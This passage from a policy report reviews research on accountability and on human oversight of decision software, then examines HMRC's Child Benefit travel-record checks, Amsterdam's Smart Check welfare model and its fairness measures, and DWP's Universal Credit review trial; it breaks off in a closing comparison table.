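Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that only a narrow form of accountability makes people more self-critical. People must know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

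People who know their audience's opinion can save effort by adopting it. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right. Those who don't know their audience's opinion and haven't yet committed themselves try to anticipate objections from several directions, which makes them consider evidence they might otherwise ignore.

Holroyd's position meets only some of these conditions. She knew before she chose that others would question her. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has publicly asked DWP for a more ambitious cut in overpayments, so an official who answers to it can guess part of what it wants to hear. By the September review, she will also be explaining a decision she has already made, and people tend to become defensive in that situation. The agency could ask someone else to prepare the evidence for that review.

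More careful thought can also make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful evidence, sometimes mixed with irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts weakened people's predictions more when they had to justify those predictions. A caseworker who must explain every decision might similarly let a claimant's polite letter reduce the weight they give to strong evidence that she has moved abroad.

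Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a simulated meeting, accountability could lead advertising agency staff to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Professional regulators did better in an experiment by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University. The results suggest that accountability improved how accurately they recalled the facts and stopped them giving too much weight to whatever they had read last.

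*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments and finds many good effects on individual decisions, but warns that the results do not always transfer to public administration. Schillemans, in *Calibrating Accountability*, observes that governments have put increasing resources into accountability without a noticeable gain in performance. One possible reason is that people in experiments usually answer to a single audience with no stake in the decision, while officials answer to several audiences that want different things.

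### Better judgement or a different threshold?

Accountability can change decisions without improving them. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine three intelligence analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a miss, another does the reverse, and the third treats the two errors as equally bad. Pressure from superiors can make any of them more or less willing to raise an alarm. But unless it also improves their information or how they use it, reducing one kind of error will increase the other.

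The same could happen in the benefits agency. If critics attack its managers over missed fraud, the managers might move from B to A and find 400 more wrong claims. If critics attack them over suspended payments, the managers might move from B to C and check 1,500 fewer eligible people. Anyone who looked at only one of these numbers would conclude that accountability had worked. A revised version of B that found 1,300 wrong claims and checked 1,700 eligible people would be better evidence of improvement, because it would beat the original on both goals.

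The agency may still want a different threshold. Tetlock and Mellers advise managers to tell analysts how many false alarms they would tolerate to avoid one miss, with separate figures for rare disasters and ordinary events. Each figure is an exchange rate between the objectives. If nobody states it, staff have to guess it from which mistakes get people into trouble.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

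Under process accountability, people have to show that they made a decision well, whatever its result. Under outcome accountability, others judge them only by the result.

The main argument for process accountability is that results depend partly on luck. People who answer only for results may also manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. The opposing argument is that process accountability can become a ritual in which staff complete every form and nobody asks whether the forms do any good.

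Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, which made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project and better at estimating probabilities. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) later reported three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgement in simple tasks, but the advantage did not extend to more complex ones.

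*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments and found no clear difference overall:

| Tasks | Experiments | Difference in performance, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) | No clear difference |
| Complex | 6 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) | Outcome accountability |
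| Simple | 3 | 0.96 (0.72 to 1.20) | Process accountability |

The split by complexity is plausible but weakly supported. Results varied widely even within each group of tasks, and the raters gave the lowest complexity score to inventing ideas for a new product, which many people would find hard. The sample sizes listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362 people, not the 1,080 reported, and two experiments have identical figures, so one entry is probably a copying error.

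In one ten-month tournament, people forecast world events. Some were held accountable for their accuracy (the outcome group), some for the quality of their reasoning (the process group) and some for both. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the errors from 0 (perfect) to 2. The outcome group scored 0.28, the group judged on both 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead was larger on later questions, which suggests that its members learned more from their results. However, the process group's explanations more often persuaded other forecasters to change their minds.

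Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the laboratory results apply to offices. In most experiments, people who were accountable for their decision process did not know which procedures the evaluator favoured, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually do know, and may follow a poor procedure because it is easy to defend. Experimenters also often interviewed the process group about their reasoning but gave the outcome group only a bonus for accuracy, so some of the benefit may have come from being treated with more respect.

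The agency cannot judge Holroyd's threshold by outcomes alone, because no result can show whether five needless checks per wrong claim was the right limit. Even the factual results are hard to measure. Under option B, the agency leaves about 97,000 claims unchecked, of which 800 are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 unchecked claims would contain about 8 wrong ones under option B and about 11 under option D. Chance alone would often move either figure by 3, so the agency would need a much larger sample to tell whether she was missing more wrong claims than she had forecast.

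An organisation can hold a decision-maker to account for both how she decides and the results. Tetlock and Mellers describe financial firms that let traders earn as much as they can within set limits on risk, but may dismiss someone who makes a profit by breaking those limits. Holroyd's decision record similarly requires her to explain how she chose B, and to decide again if certain results occur, such as more than 1,900 needless checks.

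### Blame and visible mistakes

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Oliver James and Peter John found a similar imbalance in English local elections, where governing parties lost votes after their councils received the worst official performance rating but gained none after the best.

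Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes three ways officials protect themselves. They can influence how the public sees a problem, hand responsibility to someone else, or choose policies that are easy to defend. An agency could say that its model minimises the impact on legitimate claimants, let a contractor set the threshold, or require staff to follow a fixed rule so that nobody can accuse them of poor judgement. Each can also have a good reason. A fixed rule, for instance, can protect claimants from prejudice.

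Missed fraud and wrongful suspensions come to public attention in different ways. Hardly anyone can identify an individual fraud that the agency missed, but the accounts show total overpayments every year. They don't show the time that eligible people lose, though a suspended family can talk to a reporter or its member of parliament. Pressure to find wrong claims is therefore fairly steady, while pressure to spare eligible people may rise suddenly after a scandal. An official who wanted to avoid blame might drift towards A in ordinary years and switch to C when newspapers found a sympathetic family.

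This prediction is conjecture, but research on other public services supports parts of it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied English health targets in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). After the government set a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments, some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting it. This improved the recorded waiting times because time in the ambulance did not count.

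Greater scrutiny of wrongful action can discourage officials from acting. The economist Canice Prendergast studied the Los Angeles police after the department began investigating complaints against officers more strictly in the late 1990s. Arrests fell sharply relative to reported crime, then recovered when the department relaxed the procedure. Officers could avoid complaints by arresting fewer people, and a missed arrest rarely led to a complaint. Other changes in the department may explain some of the pattern, and the study doesn't show that benefits officials would respond in the same way.

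In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) use "accountability ping-pong" for what happens when critics blame an agency for missing threats and then for raising false alarms. They want opposing sides to agree in advance on performance measures that separate estimates of probability from value judgements. For fraud checks, this would mean reporting how well the software ranks claims separately from where the agency sets the threshold.

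### Can a person correct the software?

Many rules on automated decisions require a person to oversee the software. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse by making a flawed system look safe, and an agency may feel less need to show that its software is fit for use.

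The usual worry is automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine too much. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received advice said to come from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. But in the second, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whichever source it came from.

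This selective use of advice did not appear in the third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on Dutch families. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, which is reasonable but untested. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so they do not show that people trust algorithms only as much as they should.

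In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers designed one version of the system to be fair, while another discriminated. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory version, so their oversight did not remove its bias. In later interviews, participants often put their company's interests before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

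A risk score can also change how people balance two goals. Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make imaginary decisions about pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. When participants saw an algorithm's risk assessment, their predictions became more accurate, but they also weighed risk differently in their decisions. In the loans task, they became more cautious and gave 8.3% less aid. A caseworker who sees a fraud score might likewise think more about fraud and less about the claimant's financial need. DWP's practice of hiding the score from staff could reduce this effect, although staff may still know that a case reached them because the model flagged it.

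Long use of software may also weaken the skills that overseers need. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to help find growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the type they were looking for 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

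Yet human oversight sometimes works. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used risk scores to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could look at other records and had spoken to the person making the report. An overseer who has only the score and must decide by a deadline is much less likely to notice a mistake.

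### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment. The pilots did make serious mistakes, so the case shows only that others shared responsibility, not that the pilots were blameless.

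Experiments give this idea some support. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car. But people might assign blame differently for a stopped benefit payment.

A caseworker is in a similar position because her name is on the file, but she doesn't control the threshold or the backlog it creates. She may also find it safer to follow the software. If she approves a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, her manager can ask why she ignored the warning, but if she delays an eligible claimant, she can say the software flagged the case. This is another way blame could push the agency towards more intrusive checks, though the experiments have not tested it on benefits staff.

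The problem of many hands makes a moral crumple zone more likely, because when everyone who influenced a system blames the others, the public may blame the person who signed the letter. If a minister has fixed the savings target and the finance department has refused Holroyd more staff, naming someone like her as the accountable person only moves the crumple zone from the caseworker to her.

A fair review would hold each person responsible for what they could see and change. The caseworker can answer for whether she read the evidence and gave the claimant a chance to respond. Holroyd can answer for the number of eligible people flagged, and the finance department for the delays that more staff would have prevented. The decision record should therefore also show which requests for money or information others refused.

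### What has helped

Making overseers accountable for the right result can reduce over-reliance on automated aids. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report, or to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. The agency could apply this by checking the accuracy of a sample of each caseworker's decisions, including both approved and stopped claims. Counting only the fraud she found would reward her for stopping more claims.

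The order of work matters too. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) gave 199 people advice from an AI system about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did, but people liked them less. An official under time pressure might try to avoid such a step, so the agency would need to allow time for it.

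A diagram can help people who have to explain their reasoning. In an experiment described by RSM, the Rotterdam School of Management, participants decided how much to invest and were held accountable for either their result or their written reasoning. Half of each group saw a diagram of how one measure of performance affected the next. The diagram could strongly improve decisions, even though it simplified the real relationships. A similar diagram for the agency might show how lowering the threshold increases checks, which creates a backlog and delays payments to eligible people.

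The effect of accountability can fade. Roddel (2021), in *Does accountability always work?*, reports University of Notre Dame research that found people struggle to keep suppressing their biases from one decision to the next. A single review in September may therefore be less effective than regular checks on small samples. But regular checks take staff away from claimants, and if managers announce the dates in advance, staff may be careful only when they expect to be checked.

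Green would start before the agency adopts the software. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight will work, then submit both to public review and approval. Nobody has shown that this procedure leads to better systems, but a benefits agency could test part of it cheaply. Before using the software on real cases, it could add claims with known errors to a trial caseload and count how many its staff catch. If they catch few, the agency should not rely on them to protect eligible people from a badly chosen threshold or a faulty score.

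## How was the choice made in real benefit systems?

HMRC and the city of Amsterdam both ran trials before relying on software to select benefit claims for checking. HMRC changed its procedure after the trial and then stopped Child Benefit for thousands of eligible families. Amsterdam learned from its trial that the software was not doing what the city wanted, so it abandoned the software. DWP is still testing a third system, which selects Universal Credit claims for review.

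### HMRC's pilot with travel records

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so HMRC relies on parents to report a move abroad. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC's first, conservative estimate was that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to people who had left the country, out of £13.3 billion spent on the benefit. In 2021 HMRC asked the Home Office about using the passenger records that airlines submit before each flight. The Home Office warned that these records could not show on their own where somebody lived. For example, they include people who booked a flight and never took it.

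The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share the data, required a pilot first. HMRC ran one from March to December 2024:

1. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants.
2. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death, and another 527 because payroll records suggested a continuing British job.
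4. It suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.
5. It concluded that 2,245 were ineligible and 1,411 were eligible.

HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3. HMRC also thought suspending payments at once was justified because 61% of the claimants it investigated were ineligible. But that figure measures only how often HMRC's suspicions were correct. The pilot did not test whether suspending payments first worked better than writing to claimants first.

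### The workshop of May 2025

In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials held a workshop on the national rollout. With experienced staff delayed, they moved the payroll check to the end of the process, so that it came after HMRC had stopped a family's payments. They also changed the form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), because some of these people might still qualify under the Brexit agreement. The new form had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot.

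The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one, a third change that nobody had decided on. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

The people at the workshop had enough information to forecast the effect of moving the payroll check. In the pilot, the check had cleared about one in eight of the people it covered. At that rate, HMRC would needlessly suspend payments to about 3,000 families in every 24,000 cases. A table with one row for each version of the process would have shown this. HMRC's internal auditors found that nobody had formally assessed the risk or properly considered how much risk HMRC was willing to accept. The exercise had no senior responsible owner, and no committee had to approve the move from pilot to rollout. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff had felt empowered to make these decisions themselves.

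The forecast would have been too low. When HMRC finally ran a simpler version of the payroll check that autumn, it restored payments to 5,327 families. It had stopped their money before checking records it already held, and the suspensions uncovered no wrong claims among them, so most of this burden was avoidable. HMRC says the later check was less thorough and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so a few of the 5,327 may have left.

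In June 2025, a month after the workshop, a cross-government board for data sharing reviewed HMRC's proposal for the full rollout and recommended approval. The board might have questioned the changes, but HMRC regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit and didn't mention them. The board therefore relied on results from a procedure that HMRC had already decided not to follow.

### Suspensions without a measure of their effects

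HMRC began the rollout in August 2025 with a few hundred new cases a week and increased the pace in mid-September. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Calls from claimants rose from 4% of open cases in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it needed to act, but it opened 5,240 new cases in the week of 20 October, its busiest week, and didn't stop opening them until the end of the month.

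The warning came late partly because HMRC tracked the number of ineligible claims and the losses prevented, but had no direct measure of claimants' experience and no target for it. It tracked complaints only as a total for all its Child Benefit checks, and that total did not rise.

HMRC later could not calculate how long eligible families had waited on average to get their payments back. It had finished 76% of their cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families still without a decision. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC pointed to this low total when the auditors asked about claimants' experience, but the total covers only people who asked for compensation and showed financial loss or distress.

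The overall figures also understate the problem in Northern Ireland. People who flew out from there and came home through Ireland appeared never to have returned, because they had crossed a land border. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reports that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under investigation (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% of claimants overall.

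### HMRC's defence

HMRC knew before the rollout that it would investigate some eligible families. Its equality assessment predicted that these families would make up less than 1% of recipients and face a "small additional administrational burden". HMRC preferred this to regularly asking every family to confirm that it was still eligible.

The argument is strong on total time. The 14,400 eligible people in the rollout were about 0.2% of the families receiving Child Benefit. If confirming eligibility took ten minutes, asking all 6.9 million families would take 1.15 million hours. HMRC's approach would take longer only if the 14,400 spent an average of more than about 80 hours each proving their eligibility, and few of them can have spent that long.

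But adding up hours treats ten minutes of everyone's time as interchangeable with a few families' loss of income. Universal confirmation would also find other errors, such as children who had moved to a different household, so the two policies would not bring the same benefits. More importantly, HMRC could have done better than either policy by keeping the payroll check at the start, as in the pilot, or by writing to people before it stopped their money.

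### The restart in March 2026

HMRC adopted both of these alternatives when it restarted the exercise in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four and has simplified the form. It has added ferry and rail records to the flight data and excludes people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. It began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one. Officials who had just been blamed for wrongful suspensions would be expected to be cautious, but their caution also limited the harm from any new mistake.

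Writing first costs money because people who have left are paid for longer, but the cost appears to be modest. The average family on Child Benefit has about 1.7 children and receives around £40 a week at 2026–27 rates. If HMRC had paid each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month, it would have spent about £1.6 million, some of which it could have recovered. By comparison, HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The £1.6 million comes to roughly £110 for each of the 14,400 eligible families, and in return most of them would have kept their payments during the enquiry.

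HMRC immediately suspended payments to nearly 24,000 people. It told the National Audit Office that it did so because it had done the same in similar small exercises earlier.

The £60 million was less than half the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year. Its five-year forecast was £366 million, which it planned to revise in time for HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 28 October. In September, Marks told the committee to expect less than the £350 million estimated in the 2024 Budget. He wrote that HMRC was working with the Home Office to make up some of the shortfall, possibly by searching a longer period for people who had left. Any extension would be deliberate, unlike the accidental one in 2025, and would come with safeguards, such as excluding absences that ended before the claim began.

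A group led by a director now oversees Child Benefit checks. Marks has accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations, which include stating how much risk HMRC will accept and measuring claimants' experience alongside savings. His September letter gives monthly counts of eligible and ineligible claimants, but no waiting times.

### Why the share found ineligible kept changing

Marks's figures show how misleading an early count can be.

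**Results of HMRC's first rollout, by month**

| | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

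Eligible people's cases closed first. HMRC restored thousands of payments automatically after the payroll check, and other claimants confirmed by telephone that they lived in the UK. Finding someone ineligible took longer because HMRC had to give people time to reply and had extended their deadline by four weeks. Successful challenges then slightly lowered the share of people found ineligible.

In November, 92% of completed investigations had cleared the claimant, but half the cases were still open. Depending on how those turned out, the final share of ineligible claimants could have been anything from 4% to 55%. A newspaper could have reported the 92% figure accurately, and its readers might still have concluded that HMRC was wrong about nearly everyone it suspended.

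Comparisons between the stages need just as much care, because HMRC made the payroll check at a different point in each. In the pilot, it removed people with British jobs before opening a case, so the 61% found ineligible does not include them. The rollout's 39% does, because HMRC opened cases on such people and cleared them later.

**Share found ineligible, counted in two ways**

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
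|---|---|---|
| Including people cleared by the payroll check | 54% | 39% |
| Excluding people cleared by the payroll check | 61% | 51% |

Comparing 61% with 39% therefore exaggerates the fall. Leaving the payroll cases out of both figures reduces the gap from 22 percentage points to 10. HMRC believes its telephone confirmations explain the remaining gap. If so, part of the fall reflects a lower standard of proof, which will have spared some eligible people and let some ineligible ones through.

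The same difference affects Marks's first results from the restart. Almost half of the 650 cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants, which he compares with 39% in the first rollout. But the restarted exercise removes payroll cases before opening an enquiry, so 51% is the closer comparison. The early payroll check alone would be expected to raise the share by about this much. The results are also early, since HMRC had closed only 16% of the almost 4,100 cases it had opened. People who reply quickly with good evidence may again have their cases closed first, in which case the share will rise.

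### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Before its system went live, Amsterdam considered who would bear the burden of needless investigations. Staff who process the city's welfare applications refer doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about each application and recommended investigation if the score was above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the data covered subjects such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None of the 15 pieces directly recorded gender or ethnic background, though some could be linked to them.

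*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the fullest account. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its own caseworkers. When the journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. It later ran the journalists' tests on records that privacy law did not allow it to share. Rotterdam, by contrast, had told them it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

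The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The existing process had different biases. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate people without Dutch nationality less often than Dutch people.

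### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports gives four rates for the first version, which allow us to work out what happened to every 1,000 applicants in each group.

**Smart Check's first version, per 1,000 applicants (calculated from Lighthouse Reports' rates)**

| | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
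| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

City staff judged which applications were "worth investigating", and the label does not mean that the applicant committed fraud. By these counts, staff judged 60% of applications from people without Dutch citizenship worth investigating, and 47% of those from Dutch citizens. In ordinary work, staff had flagged about 7% of people, so these applicants were probably not typical.

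Each measure of fairness compares a different share between the two groups.

**The four measures**

| Measure | What it divides | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged, by everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, by everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, by everyone not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
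| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, by everyone flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

People without Dutch citizenship fared worse under the model on the first three measures. Dutch citizens fared worse on the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

A better model could narrow several of these gaps at once, but an imperfect one cannot close them all if the groups really do differ in how often their applications are worth investigating. The following identity shows why, where p is the share of a group's applications worth investigating and FDR is the false discovery rate:

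false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × share of the applications worth investigating that the model flags

If the model had the same false discovery rate for both groups and flagged the same share of each group's applications worth investigating, the last two terms would be equal. But p / (1 − p) is about 1.48 for people without Dutch citizenship and 0.89 for Dutch citizens, so among people whose applications were in order, those without Dutch citizenship would still be about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged.

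However, the conflict depends on p, which comes from staff judgements that the city admitted were open to interpretation. If staff were quicker to find fault with applications from foreigners, some of the difference between the groups would come from that bias. Better evidence about which applications were really wrong might then have reduced the conflict.

### Why the city equalised the false positive share

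Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted each group to bear an equal part of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on how efficiently the model made predictions.

The measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. An agency needs only the results of the investigations it has already carried out and the size of each group. For the false positive rate, it must also know how many of the people it did not investigate had nothing wrong with their applications, which it can estimate only by investigating a sample of them.

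But an equal false positive share does not give honest applicants an equal risk. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 people in each group. Among people whose applications were not worth investigating, it would flag 37% of those without Dutch citizenship and 28% of Dutch citizens. An applicant without Dutch citizenship who had done everything correctly could reasonably complain that her risk was higher because other people in her group had made more mistakes.

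Equalising the false positive rate would address her complaint but spread the total burden less evenly. If the rate were 30% for both groups, the model would wrongly flag 121 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch citizenship and 159 of every 1,000 Dutch citizens. Someone who cares most about what each community goes through would prefer the city's measure, while someone who cares most about how the city treats each honest applicant would prefer the false positive rate. Amsterdam gave a defensible reason for its choice, which allows others to challenge its reasoning.

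### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted when it trained the model. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and a suspicious application.

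The city's change, which corrected only for nationality, made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal on the test data. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The disparity also grew for full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months, this time with real investigations. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists it as April to July. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for these gaps, so some of the reversal may be due to chance.

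The city also investigated more people than before, but the share of investigations that proved worthwhile hardly changed. In late November 2023, it announced that it was shelving the project.

The register now lists the algorithm as out of use, but the entry still includes claims, written before the pilot results came in, that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process did and reduces needless investigations. The entry does not mention that the pilot found more investigations and new biases.

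### What was a value choice and what went wrong technically

The choice of fairness measure did not cause the pilot to fail. The model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. The city had trained it on past investigations, where more than half of the cases were worth investigating, and then used it on ordinary applications, where far fewer were. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reweighting had balanced the groups in one set of applications, and the balance did not carry over to the next. The city could have had the same two problems if it had chosen to equalise the false positive rate.

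Amsterdam's decision to stop was partly a value choice. If the city investigated more people and the same share of investigations proved worthwhile, it must also have found more applications with something wrong. The pilot therefore did not show that the model was worse on both goals, and somebody who gave priority to finding wrong applications might have kept it. But Amsterdam had said beforehand that it wanted fewer investigations, a better success rate and less bias, and the model achieved none of these. Because it had stated these aims in advance, the city could justify stopping without deciding how many needless investigations it would accept to find one more wrong application.

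The city could not tell precisely how much better or worse the model was than its caseworkers, because the model screened every application during the pilot. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers instead would have provided a similar group for comparison.

### Universal Credit reviews

DWP still has time to make these choices openly. In 2026 it began testing a machine-learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff review claims that may be incorrect. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always decide each case. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP says it must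 keep some of the selection criteria secret so that people cannot evade them.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. DWP estimates that it overpays the same share of all Universal Credit claims, which suggests that the present reviews are no better than picking claims at random. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not count the same errors over the same period. But it gives DWP a minimum standard for the new model, and reviewing a random sample of claims alongside the trial would make the comparison reliable.

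Even a successful model would leave a choice about how to use the improvement. Suppose DWP carries out 100,000 reviews, finds 21,000 errors and reviews 79,000 people whose payments are correct. A model that raised the success rate to 30% would let it do either of the following, or something in between:

| | Reviews | Errors found | People with correct payments reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present success rate of 21% | 100,000 | 21,000 | 79,000 |
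| Use the improvement to find more errors | 100,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Use the improvement to spare more people | 70,000 | 21,000 | 49,000 |

Both new options are better than the present one, so whoever runs the trial could call either a success. Choosing the second row over the third means finding 9,000 more errors and reviewing 21,000 more people whose payments are correct, about 2.3 for each additional error.

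The government's public targets favour the second row. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announcement *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* (October 2026) repeats a plan to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt, but sets no corresponding limit on how many eligible people DWP may check. It also promises tougher checks on Universal Credit claimants who go abroad, and DWP has been considering whether to use travel data as HMRC did.

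Parliament has had trouble getting figures about the burden. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals proved correct, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no results for any group (Spencer and Greenwood 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). Her answer can be accurate even though DWP uses models to select claims, because staff examine each claim first and a review for accuracy is not a fraud investigation. But claimants whom the software selects still bear the burden of the review.

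The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* (2026) recommends that DWP give staff clearer guidance on how much risk they may take when trying new ideas. HMRC's workshop had no such guidance.

### Who chose, what they saw and what they measured

| | HMRC, Child Benefit | Amsterdam, Smart Check | DWP, Universal Credit reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
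| Who chose | Staff at a workshop, with no senior owner | "The city", with no official named by Lighthouse Reports | DWP, whose permanent secretary has defended the trial |
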